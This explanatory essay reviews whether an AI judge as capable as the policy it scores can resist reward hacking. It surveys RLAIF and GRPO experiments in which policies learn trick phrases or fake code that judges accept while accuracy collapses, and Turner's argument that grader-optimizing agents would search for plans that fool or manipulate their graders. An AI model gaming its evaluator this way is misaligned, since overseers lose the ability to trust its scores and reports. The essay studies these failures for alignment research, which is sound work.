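# Does an AI judge as capable as the system it scores resist being exploited?

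## The question and how it is tested

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, improves at a task when its training rewards good outputs over bad ones. People can decide which outputs are good, but they are slow and expensive, so developers now often use a second model instead. Researchers call the model in training the *policy* and the model that scores its outputs the *judge*. In each round of training, the policy writes outputs, the judge scores them, and a training algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

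The loop responds only to the score. If the judge overrates some kind of output, such as long or confident answers, the policy produces more of it, and the score rises while quality stays the same or falls. This is reward hacking, or *exploitation* of the judge. An obvious remedy is a better judge, which would presumably have to keep improving as the policy does. The question is whether a judge as capable as the policy can prevent exploitation.

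### The loop in practice

The mildest form of the loop does not change the policy. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes n outputs for one prompt and the system keeps whichever the judge scores highest. At n = 1 the judge has no influence. As n grows, more of the winning output's lead may come from the judge's mistakes, even if the policy is not trying to deceive anyone. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) had language models judge short programs whose correctness they could check by running them. Prompting a model to write answers that would win the judge over did not raise the judge's scores. But when they selected the programs the judge scored highest from a set of honestly written ones, a wide gap opened between the scores and the test results.

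Reinforcement learning goes further, because it changes the policy itself. Many recent experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty graders. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, often eight, and the judge scores each. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive adjusted scores more likely and those with negative ones less likely. If the judge accepts four answers out of eight, each of the four gets an adjusted score of about 0.9. If it accepts only one, that answer gets about 2.5, so a single trick that works on a problem the policy cannot solve has a large effect on the update. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes.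 Each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and after a few hundred steps the policy may be writing things it almost never wrote at the start. *Selection pressure* is how hard either method searches for a high score. Researchers measure it by n, or by the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from their starting distribution.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a judge that gives each output a single number. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the people with a model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google tested two versions in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. In one, a language model labelled pairs of outputs and a reward model learned from the labels. In the other, there was no reward model, and the language model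 rated each new output from 1 to 10 during training. On summarization, when the labeller was the same size as the policy, human raters preferred the trained policy to its starting point 68% of the time, against 71% with a much larger labeller. On helpful dialogue, the judge was the model that the policy started from, and raters still preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. So a judge as capable as the policy can produce gains that people recognize, at least under the optimization pressure that Lee and colleagues applied. Newer systems often add a rubric. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a setup in which the judge decides whether the output meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

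### The hidden gold standard

Exploiting the judge and improving at the task both raise the judge's score, so the score alone can't distinguish them. Researchers therefore need a second measure, called the *gold standard*, which they treat as the truth and keep out of the reward. If the policy were trained on this measure, it could learn to exploit it too.

An answer key is enough to check the judge's scores on problems with definite answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The judge saw only the problem and the proposed solution, and Wang separately compared the final answers with the key. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, calls an answer key used this way a hidden anchor.

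Helpfulness and good writing have no answer key. Human ratings could be used instead, but a study needs a great many of them, at many levels of selection pressure, to measure effects that are often small. To avoid collecting so many, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets, whose count is the usual measure of a model's size). This model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used the labels to train smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to act as judges. They then optimized against the small models and tracked the large model's score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same design, with a gold-standard model of 70 billion parameters and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion.

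A gold standard makes it possible to measure exploitation. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) track, for each kind of trick, the share of outputs that the gold standard marks wrong but the judge accepts. They call it exploitation only when that share is at least 5 percentage points above its value before training at two consecutive evaluations. The starting value already includes the judge's ordinary mistakes, so those do not count as exploitation.

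Gold standards also make mistakes. A rule that compares answers with a key tends to reject correct answers in an unexpected format. Lyu and colleagues checked their rule by hand on 200 answers and found five errors, all of them correct answers rejected for lacking the required box. Such errors can look like exploitation, because when a policy drifts from the expected format, the rule may reject correct answers that the judge rightly accepts. Wang checked 300 apparent cases of exploitation from runs where the format had drifted and found that 17 were misreadings of the answer, too few to change the overall result. Using a model as the gold standard is riskier, because the policy may learn to fool it too. This happened in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used a 120-billion-parameter model as its gold standard.

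### A worked example

Suppose a policy gets 20% of its problems right, and a judge accepts 95% of right answers (its true-positive rate) and 10% of wrong ones (its *false-positive rate*). Out of 1,000 answers, the judge accepts 190 of the 200 right ones and 80 of the 800 wrong ones. About 70% of the 270 accepted answers are right, compared with 20% of all the answers, so the judge is useful as a filter.

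Another common measure of a judge is its *AUC*, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1. The judge in the example can only accept or reject, so many pairs tie. If each tie counts as half, its AUC is 0.925.

Now suppose that the 80 wrong answers the judge accepts share a phrase or layout that it passes every time. A policy that uses this trick on every problem would score 100%, while one that solves every problem would score only 95%, because the judge rejects one right answer in twenty. The trick is also likely to be much easier to learn than the task. Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores higher, so the 1,000 answers might change as follows.

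| Stage of training | Right | Wrong, with the trick | Wrong, without it | Pass rate | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 80 | 720 | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| Midway | 100 | 600 | 300 | 69.5% | 10% | 67% |
| End | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Each row's pass rate comes from Zhou's formula, which adds accuracy times the true-positive rate to the share of wrong answers times the false-positive rate. The judge does not change, and it would give the same answer the same verdict at the start and at the end. Its false-positive rate rises from 10% to 100% only because the mix of answers it grades changes. A false-positive rate therefore depends on the outputs graded as well as on the judge, so a rate measured on an untrained policy's answers may be a poor guide to the rate on the trained policy's answers.

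Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran a very similar test in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Their policy, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, initically got about 20% of sums of several decimal numbers right. Training against a correct checker raised this to 85.6%. They then changed the checker to also accept any output containing the word "python". The policy learned to write what looked like Python code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%. Making the checker accept the word "Certainly" instead did less damage. The policy opened with the word but still did mostly sound arithmetic, and ended at 64.3%. Even when the checker accepted a random half of all wrong answers, the policy reached 82.2%.

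Whether a grader's errors are random or patterned matters more than any single figure. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows mathematically that, if the errors are random, learning goes in the right direction whenever the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The judge in the worked example meets that condition, accepting 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, but it fails because its errors follow a pattern that the policy can produce at will. Such a pattern does harm only if the policy can find it. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" run with a model that never wrote the word, the flaw did no harm.

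Ordinary language-model judges have exploitable flaws even when researchers don't plant any. In one of Wang's pairings, a policy with half a billion parameters trained against an unmodified judge about three times its size. The share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 62% to 100%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

### What "as capable as the policy" can mean

That judge had more parameters than its policy. Parameter count is the easiest comparison to make, and experimenters often vary it because they can do so within one family of models without changing much else. Across families it is a rough guide to capability. Wang found that judges of the same size from different developers differed widely in how much the policy exploited them.

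A more direct way to compare the two systems is to give the judge the policy's problems and count how many it solves. But the judge's job is to tell good outputs from bad, which is a separate and often easier skill (the generator–verifier gap). Checking a finished sudoku, for example, is easier than solving one. AUC and the false-positive rate measure how well the judge tells good outputs from bad.

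Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested how closely solving and checking skill are related, using 15 models in both roles. Across all problems, better solvers were better checkers. The link was weaker on hard problems. In hard mathematics, checking accuracy levelled off at around 65%, where guessing gives 50%, and better solvers did little better. Checking skill also depended on which model had written the answers. One judge with 72 billion parameters rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. The weak model's errors tended to be easy to spot, such as self-contradictions. Strong models would make an early mistake and then reason from it consistently, so the wrong answer read like a right one. A fixed judge may therefore get worse at checking a policy because the policy is improving, before any exploitation begins.

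Judges also differ in how much computation they use for each verdict. The same model can give a score at once or write out its reasoning first. Lee and colleagues used direct scoring, which reads the rating off the model's probabilities for a single word. Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges that could write thousands of words before giving a score, and grading could take at least as much computation as the policy's own writing.

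A judge can match the policy in one of these senses and fall well short in another. Wang paired a policy and a judge with 1.5 billion parameters each. The policy solved 61% of the test problems and the judge solved 60.5%, yet the judge's AUC on that policy's answers was only 0.677, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A claim about whether equal judges resist exploitation therefore means little unless it specifies the sense of "equal".

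One position is that a judge as capable as the policy will detect attempts to exploit it. Another is that any learned judge overrates some inputs, and optimization will find them. Reddy M and Karmakar offer support for both. On two sets of coding problems, their stronger judge was significantly more robust under best-of-n selection than their weaker one, but they still argue that a strong enough optimizer eventually exploits any fixed model of correctness. Both can be true if a better judge only increases the selection pressure needed to exploit it.

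## The proposal that the judge keep pace with the agent

The idea that a judge should be as capable as the agent it scores is older than the language models now used as both. Much of it comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who wanted to give a powerful AI system a goal without first writing down everything people value.

### From judging worlds to judging actions

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defines the AI's goal as the conclusion that a mathematical model of one human brain would reach if it could reflect for centuries in an imagined environment with unlimited computing power. (Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for describing what is good by describing how to find out.) The blogger erabinov, in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, likens this to defining a number as the count of primes below 2^(2^100), which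 is easy to state and very hard to compute. A participant in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the AI would only have to reason about the likely conclusion, not run the model. A person can already guess, for example, that centuries of reflection would not end in approval of torture.

The same discussion raised a weakness in the proposal. Suppose the definition contains only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, from which nobody can in practice recover the original. The definition still picks out the same brain and the same conclusion, but an AI that cannot reverse the hash can't work out from it that torture is bad. Even an ideal judge doesn't help an agent that cannot predict its verdicts. Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate solution, and claimed only that pursuing such a goal would not obviously have terrible consequences.

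Judging the whole future is also hard for the judge. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano proposed judging actions instead of worlds. The agent takes the action a with the highest expected U′(a), where U′(a) is how good he would judge a to be after idealized reflection. This judge still has to foresee consequences, but it "just needs to be as wise as the AI itself". If the AI cannot anticipate that people would like an action because of some distant effect, that effect cannot guide its choice anyway.

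This is an early form of the claim that an equally capable judge is enough, but its reasoning covers only ignorance. If the judge and agent both miss a consequence, the agent can't take advantage of the judge's mistake. But a real judge, unlike an idealized one, can know everything the agent knows and still overrate certain outputs, and the argument gives no reason to expect the agent to avoid those outputs.

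Christiano's 2014 essay on *approval-directed agents* brought the idea closer to something an engineer could build. An agent, Arthur, estimates how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them, so the less capable of the two limits how good his decisions can be. At chess he would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if he could find better ones. In return, Christiano expected the design to fail gracefully. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do mediocre work, and somebody would soon notice.

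Training experiments support only part of that. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded any answer containing the word "python", their policy did nothing hostile, but it almost entirely stopped solving math problems correctly. Christiano had foreseen the risk that an agent maximizing approval might find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he doesn't understand them. He proposed making Arthur's internal steps subject to approval as well. Arthur would do a calculation because Hugh would approve of doing it, and Hugh would not approve of a search for his own mistakes. This seems hard to impose on a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, because the reward usually depends on the finished output and the intermediate computation is mostly unreadable.

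### Keeping the judge ahead

If the judge limits the agent, the agent can improve only if the judge does. In Christiano's plan for this, *iterated amplification*, a person is at first smarter than the AI and can train it directly. As the AI approaches human ability, the person uses several copies of it as assistants, and together they are again more capable than the single system they are training. Copies of the newly trained system then become the next assistants.

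*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) proposed a version built on reward models, called *recursive reward modelling*. People first train agents on tasks they can judge unaided, then use those agents to help them judge harder tasks. To evaluate a design for a computer chip, for example, a person might rely on separate helpers that estimate its speed, calculate how much heat it gives off and look for security holes. The person's assisted verdicts train a reward model, which is used to train the chip-designing agent. That agent may then help people judge a harder task. The scheme needs evaluation to be easier than production at every level. Errors must also not build up, since a bias in the early helpers can enter the reward that trains every later agent.

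Even a judge that stays more capable than the agent may be unable to tell good outputs from bad. The LessWrong wiki's article *Informed oversight* describes a strong judge B that rewards a weaker agent A for an output y. Maximizing B's score is the same as maximizing real value only if the score estimates that value at least as well as A could. A may have reached y through reasoning that B never did, and y alone may not reveal that reasoning.

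Suppose A solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and gives B part of the completed grid. B can solve the puzzle too, but B's solutions mostly differ from A's, so B cannot tell whether A's fragment belongs to any complete solution. The article's cleaner example uses a one-way function O, such as the hash function SHA-256, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. A string y is defined as valuable if y = O(111x) for some x. A can choose any x, put 111 in front of it and apply O. B sees only y and would have to reverse O to check its value, which B could not do even if it were moderately more intelligent than A.

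In both examples A could show its work by handing over the full grid or the string x. Now suppose that y is valuable if it does *not* come from any short x in this way. An honest A picks a string at random and has nothing to hand over to prove it. Pictures that must not contain hidden messages pose the same difficulty. B could reward A properly if it could observe how A chose its output, but that requires some understanding of how A works internally.

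Christiano's hope for a secure judge therefore depends on the judge being smarter than the agent and seeing some of the agent's thinking. An attacker needs only one weakness while a defender has to guard them all, so seeing an attack being prepared tells the defender where to look. One objection is that the agent may not be preparing an attack. Training reinforces whatever line of thought earns a high reward, including one on an unrelated subject that happens to trigger a flaw in the judge. A judge reading the agent's thoughts would then find nothing suspicious. In this case the judge has to withstand the training process, whose power to find flaws depends on how many outputs it tries as well as on how clever the policy is, so a judge as capable as the policy can still be exploited.

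### Is checking easier than producing?

A judge with the same abilities as the agent has an advantage over it only if checking an answer takes less ability than producing one. Computer scientists make this comparison precise with the classes P and NP. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, and it is in P if the computer can also find a solution quickly. Checking a completed Sudoku takes one pass over the grid, while the known methods for solving very large ones can require enormous searches. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean some problems are harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it.

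Jan Leike, who was then leading alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that the pattern extends far beyond formal problems. Shoppers can compare two smartphones without knowing how to build one, and reviewing a research paper takes much less work than writing it. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he said that people are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large program, but that once a second model points out a possible bug, it is much easier to decide whether it is real. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, notes that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly check whether it is working.

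John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks that checking is not easier than solving in general. The usual intuition comes from NP, a class of problems defined by having solutions that are easy to check, so it supports only the much weaker claim that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy. His counterexample is a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it halts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth names this disagreement as the main difference between his outlook and Christiano's. If solutions are generally easy to verify, people can safely delegate work to AI systems. Wentworth suspects that most of the ordinary goods in his own house have defects he would discover only by researching them closely.

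One good reply to the halting example is that the judge doesn't have to classify every program, because it can reward only those that obviously halt. A customer who asks for a program that halts, and receives one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, can likewise ask for another. Such a judge turns down many good outputs, however, and training stalls if the policy never produces one that the judge can verify. The approach also requires a judge that reliably rejects what it cannot check. Language-model judges often accept such outputs, and policies trained against them have learned to exploit this.

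Leike's software example also has a gap. A helper that reports bugs makes those bugs easy to check, but the judge still has to guess whether there are others. One input on which the program fails is enough to prove a bug, while the absence of bugs usually has no such short proof because it is a claim about every possible input. Similarly, anyone can check that a chair holds a person's weight, but not whether the manufacturer treated it with something toxic. Debate is meant to leave fewer flaws unreported by giving a second model an incentive to expose them in the first model's answer.

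I think Leike is right about much of everyday evaluation, but Wentworth's cases matter more for exploitation. Training moves the policy toward outputs that score well, and the bad outputs that score well are the ones whose flaws the judge cannot see.

### What measurements of the gap show

To measure how much better a model is at checking answers than at producing them, researchers can have it grade its own answers. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) define one version of the *generation–verification gap* as the share of its own answers that a model grades correctly, minus the share it gets right. If the judge in the earlier worked example had written the 1,000 answers itself, it would have got 20% of them right and graded 91% correctly, a gap of 71 percentage points.

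That number overstates the model's skill, because a grader that rejected everything would be correct 80% of the time on the same answers. Davidson and colleagues subtract this kind of baseline when they measure how well a model checks users' claims. Subtracting it here leaves an advantage of 11 points.

*Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2024) measured how much a model's accuracy rises when it keeps only the answers that it scores highest itself. On mathematics problems, models trained with more computation gained more relative to their room for improvement. On factual questions there was little or no gain. Only the largest models gained on Sudoku, even though its solutions are easy to check. Repeatedly training each model on its own selected answers stopped producing gains within about two or three rounds. Those models are now old, and I would not rely on the sizes of the gains. The Sudoku result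 still matters because it shows that a particular neural network may be unable to carry out a check even when an easy one exists, a distinction that the NP analogy misses.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, use nearly the same term for a shortfall in checking. When a model writes many answers to a hard problem, one is often right, but the judge fails to pick it out. Their system, Weaver, combines the scores of many imperfect judges and reward models, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. It estimates reliability largely from the pattern of agreement among them, so it needs few labelled answers. Weaver roughly matched the accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks, using a 70-billion-parameter model to write the answers and judges no larger than that.

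So a group of judges, none more capable than the policy, can select much better than any one of them alone. However, this result came from selecting among the outputs of a fixed policy. Combining judges cancels their independent errors but doesn't remove a flaw they all share, and training a policy against the combination would reward the policy for finding such a flaw.

Davidson and colleagues studied where the gap comes from. They invented facts, such as a made-up drug that cures a made-up disease, so that no model could have encountered them before. They wrote 25 facts in each of six categories and restated each fact in ten training sentences. They then trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences. At each pass, they tested whether the model could produce the fact when asked, and whether it could accept a correct version and reject a false one.

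The models learned to check facts before they could produce them. Production usually caught up later in training, closing the gap, though the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 Mini kept a gap throughout. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, production collapsed while checking declined more slowly, so the gap opened again. Davidson and colleagues found a similar sequence in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash when they asked about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor check answers that had very little public coverage, could check but not produce those with more, and could do both for those with plenty.

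A judge's advantage on facts is therefore a stage in learning, and a model may have none on the facts it knows best or least. More worryingly, when the researchers rewrote the training sentences to give a fact a new answer, the models began to produce the new answer and nearly stopped producing the old one, but they still accepted both as correct. A judge in this state would give full reward to a policy that still gave the outdated answer, and the judge's own answers would rarely reveal the error.

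### Judgments with no answer key

All these measurements depend on somebody knowing the right answer. A judge of values has to decide whether an action is acceptable, or which of two replies a thoughtful person would prefer, and there is no answer key for either question. The NP analogy does not help either, because it requires an existing scoring rule, and value judgments lack one. Choosing the best refrigerator, for example, is not a problem in NP, because nobody has written down the function that scores refrigerators. With that function, a shopper could score every model on sale and buy the one with the highest score.

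Models may still be better at judging quality than at producing it. Davidson and colleagues call this the aesthetic gap and note that language models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own even when they can't match it. But that advantage is hard to measure without an answer key. Agreement among judges is weaker evidence in that case, because judges that share a taste for confident prose can agree with each other and still be wrong.

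Another difficulty is that the judge's score has to include a forecast, since, as Christiano observed, nobody can train an agent by waiting forty years to see how its decisions turn out. He suggested asking the judge for comparisons, which are easier to make than absolute ratings. Two agents propose actions, and each earns reward according to how much better its proposal looks. At the equilibrium of this game, neither agent proposes anything that the judge can clearly see is worse than another option the agent could think of. He also relaxed the requirement on the reward, which need not capture human preferences perfectly as long as the agent cannot predict which of two equally rewarded outcomes people would prefer. Even this weaker requirement may not be enough, since training can settle on the worse outcome without any agent having predicted this preference.

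Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had long presented specifying human values as a central difficulty. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had already supplied much of such a specification. He pointed out that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person, and that anyone could query it. He took this as evidence that specifying values was easier than MIRI had suggested, but granted that being able to specify them did not make any AI system care about them.

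Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of MIRI, replied that he had misread their argument. They had always expected an advanced AI to understand what people value. They thought the hard part was getting it to pursue those values as its own goals.

Much of this exchange concerns what MIRI had claimed in earlier years, but Barnett also makes a good point about judging that the replies don't refute. A judge has to give good verdicts, whatever its own goals are, and RLAIF works as well as it does because language models often give them. His evidence comes from ordinary cases, though, and a model that agrees with people about nearly every situation they think to describe may still be wrong about the situations an optimizer would select.

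### Averages and worst cases

Suppose a judge wrongly gives its top score to one output in 10,000 and is otherwise accurate. In best-of-n sampling with n = 100, the chance that the candidates include at least one such output is about 1%. With n = 10,000 it is about 63%. A judge that makes this error a tenth as often lowers that to about 10%, but the chance is again about 63% at n = 100,000, so exploiting the better judge takes ten times as many samples. Reinforcement learning can reach the same chance faster than sampling, because once it has found such an output it makes similar ones more common.

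Reddy M and Karmakar show what must be true for a judge's average quality to be enough. In their model, the judge's scores and the true values are standardized and jointly normal, with correlation ρ. The expected true value of the output chosen from N candidates is then ρ times the expected highest score, or roughly ρ√(2 ln N). A judge with ρ = 0.5 therefore delivers half the gain of a perfect judge at every N. Choosing from more candidates always helps because the model contains no special outputs on which the judge is badly wrong.

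Their experiments with small programs did not follow the model. The task was to recover a hidden four-instruction program in a language with six instructions. A candidate's true score was the share of eight test cases it got right. The judge was a simple statistical model, trained on 1,000 scored programs for each task, that scored candidates by which instructions appeared and in what pairs. Random candidates had an average true score of 0.079. Running 2,048 candidates and choosing the best raised this to 0.831. When the judge chose instead, the true score peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 at 2,048, while the judge's own scores kept rising.

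In a larger language, with about ten billion possible programs, the true score levelled off without falling. There, a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 0.32 of the exact checker's result at 4,096 candidates. Language models judging real code had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the test results, yet at 32 candidates they achieved 0.74 of what an exact checker would have. The result depended on how well a judge ranked the candidates it scored highest, and the ordinary correlation is a poor measure of that.

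The gap measured on a model's own answers is an average of the same kind. In the worked example, it would fall from 71 points to zero by the end of training, when every answer is wrong and contains the trick. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, draws the more radical conclusion from errors like these that designers should not build agents that aim at a grader's approval.

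## A planner that searches for its grader's mistakes

In two essays from 2022, the earlier one with Garrett Baker, Turner imagined designers who want an AI system to make as many diamonds as possible. They build a *grader*, a judge that reads a plan and estimates how many diamonds it would produce, and they train an agent to propose plans that the grader rates highly. If the training works perfectly, the agent wants only high grades. Turner's point is that this agent doesn't care about diamonds. It will make them if that earns the best grade, but it will prefer a bizarre plan if the grader gives that plan a higher grade.

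Turner illustrated the difference with a mother whose son is misbehaving at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, which makes him a *value-child*. Or she can make him care about choosing plans that she would rate as hard-working and well-behaved, which makes him an *evaluation-child*. At first the boy does his homework either way. But the evaluation-child chooses his plans by consulting a mental model of his mother, and as he gets to know her better, he discovers the model's quirks. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so the model gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym, and he starts spending time there. Once he is far cleverer, he works out the model's whole procedure and finds that writing a certain string of symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees gets a rating of ten million, where a good day at school gets an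 eight or a nine.

The value-child has no use for this discovery, because scribbling on a blackboard isn't hard work. He still evaluates plans. In Turner's account, he notices that his friends' talk about a video game will distract him in math class, so he makes an excuse to walk away. His evaluations help him choose among the few plans that occur to him, but he never searches for the plan with the highest possible rating. Similarly, a man might think of five ways to spend a day with his brother and pick the one that sounds most fun. He is using a grader, but Turner would call him a *grader-optimizer* only if his sole aim were to find the plan he would rate as the most fun.

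### The argument in steps

The argument has four premises:

1. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the planning horizon. With ten actions available at each step, there are 10^12 plans of 12 steps and 10^24 plans of 24 steps.
2. A learned grader badly overrates some of these plans.
3. An agent that wants high grades prefers an overrated plan to an honest one with a lower grade, so it searches for overrated plans.
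4. A capable enough agent finds them.

If all four are true, a capable agent of this kind carries out a plan that the grader overrates and makes diamonds only by luck.

The number of possible plans matters less than it may seem. Picking the highest of many imperfect estimates tends to pick an overestimate, an effect called the *optimizer's curse*. But if the grader's errors on N plans were independent and normally distributed, the largest error would on average stay below √(2 ln N) standard deviations. That limit is 7.4 for the 12-step plans and 10.5 for the 24-step ones, so squaring the number of plans adds only about three standard deviations. A planner could also correct for the curse by discounting very high grades. The blackboard trick is different because it raises the grade about a millionfold. Discounting may not help there, since it relies on an estimate of how reliable the grader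 is, and a wide search also finds plans for which that estimate is wrong. Turner's conclusion therefore depends on the grader having rare, enormous errors and on the agent being able to find them.

A grader that gives full marks to one exact sequence of actions, and zero to everything else, has no such errors. A correspondent put this example to Turner, who accepted it and narrowed his claim. He said nobody knows how to build an agent that searches all plans for the highest grade, finds one its designers could not have specified themselves, and still does what they wanted. He also expected little trouble when the agent has only a few actions to choose from. Christiano's Arthur, who takes whichever action Hugh would rate highest, is also a grader-optimizer, and Turner expected him to find serious exploits once an action could be as complex as three paragraphs of English.

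Turner's argument concerns what an agent wants, not the use of grades in training. He had no objection to using a grader to train an agent to care about diamonds. An agent rewarded for touching diamonds may come to want diamonds, or something that usually accompanied them, without ever wanting the reward. Turner was also not describing an agent that tampers with the grader's hardware, since the grade could be purely hypothetical, such as the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while.

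This puts most experiments with language-model judges outside Turner's argument, because in them a sampler or a training algorithm does the searching and the policy need not want a high score. Turner adds the case where the agent itself searches deliberately, using everything it knows about the judge, and keeps searching after training ends.

### Whether an equally capable grader escapes

Turner considered a proposal to improve the grader and agent together so that the agent can never exploit the grader. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an agent of its own level, and about 90% confident that the same holds for a grader reasonably smarter than the agent. These are personal estimates based on an argument, not on measurements. He argued that checking a plan may be easier than writing one when the writer is honest, but not when the writer knows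 how the checker works and designs the plan to defeat it. Skill at the task may not be enough protection, since Go programs that beat every human player can lose to much weaker opponents.

The grader also has less information than the agent. Each run scores a single plan without access to the scores given to others. Turner imagined it grading a plan to help at a soup kitchen, with no way to tell whether 20 is a high score or a low one. Another run, grading a plan for political activism, might use a different scale. The agent can compare many such grades, at least in its own predictions, and choose the plan that happens to be graded on a generous scale.

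In one of Turner's examples, the grader is a group of enhanced humans who deliberate for 5,000 years, and a long enough plan could still manipulate them into returning a huge score. The cryptographer Wei Dai was less pessimistic. He said that in their place he would spend the first 4,999 years improving his judgment before looking at the plan, and return an error if he still felt unsure. Turner answered that the agent would still exploit the grader unless the whole procedure was robust to every possible input.

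Dai's other, stronger suggestion is that a very capable grader could work out the right plan by itself, then give full marks only to a proposal that matches it word for word. Turner called this a good point and kept his position only tentatively. Persuasive text can't fool such a grader, because the grader only checks whether the text matches. But the grader must be able to do the whole task, which leaves the agent only to guess the answer. A judge as capable as the policy can get some of this protection on arithmetic by solving the problem first and comparing final answers, provided its own answer is right. It can't get this protection on an essay or a business plan, where thousands of different outputs would be acceptable.

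Turner also thought that building a secure grader would be wasteful even if it were possible, because one part of the system would use computation to look for flaws while another used it to defend against them. Dai had worried that agents which search all plans for the highest grade would outcompete agents which don't. Turner expected the reverse, because an agent that searches everywhere has to harden its evaluations against the worst plans it could come across. A commenter asked whether the wider search might find enough good plans to justify the extra computation. Turner replied that an agent with the right values can also search widely while avoiding plans likely to mislead it. He granted that once a hardened grader exists, both kinds of agent would need about the same computation, but the designers would still have to do the extra work of making the grader secure.

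### Replies about values, simple graders and ensembles

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, agreed that grader-optimizers have this problem but thought the comparison was unfair, because Turner gives the value-child the right values and the evaluation-child a flawed grader. Real training might produce a child who values *challenging* work and enrols in harder and harder courses while his marks fall. Similarly, an agent meant to value diamonds might come to value pictures of diamonds because somebody once rewarded a picture by mistake. Or it might value any pretty transparent stone and fill the universe with quartz. Strong selection for something slightly wrong is dangerous in either design. Shah added that a grader does not have to be perfect, as long as the agent it grades cannot exploit its errors.

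Turner answered that values can be somewhat off without disaster. If one person is fanatical about pink diamonds and another about white ones, both will make diamonds, while an agent that wants high *estimates* of diamonds may make none. An agent that values diamonds also has a reason to avoid being fooled about them, since its mistakes leave it with fewer diamonds, whereas a grader-optimizer gains from the same mistakes. Shah doubted that the contrast was so sharp. An agent running fleets of diamond factories would look for cheaper methods and would keep having to decide whether a slightly less pure stone still counts. In doing so, it would test its own concept of a diamond much as a grader-optimizer tests its grader.

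Turner is right that an agent's motive affects how hard it looks for errors. But Shah's reply matters more for a judge used in training, because the judge's scores help form the agent's values, and the agent may come to want whatever the judge overrates. Even when the aim is a value-child, training still needs a judge that resists exploitation.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought the argument worked only against simple, fixed graders that judge plans solely by their consequences and face an enormous range of strange plans. A better grader might compare each plan with a billion graded patterns and take a weighted average. Losing a few patterns would hardly change its verdicts, and it could mark a plan down for being sketchy despite excellent predicted results. Byrnes also thought that giving the agent its own values only hid the conflict. If its idea of a diamond differs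 from the designers', it will find plans that it considers clever but they consider exploits. After the two had talked, Turner attributed the disagreement to his own unclear writing. He then added the definition his argument now rests on, that a grader-optimizer's main or only goal is the grade.

The billion-pattern grader is less safe than it sounds, because an agent that understands the grader can search for a plan that triggers many favourable patterns at once. Deleting patterns at random is a milder test than such a search.

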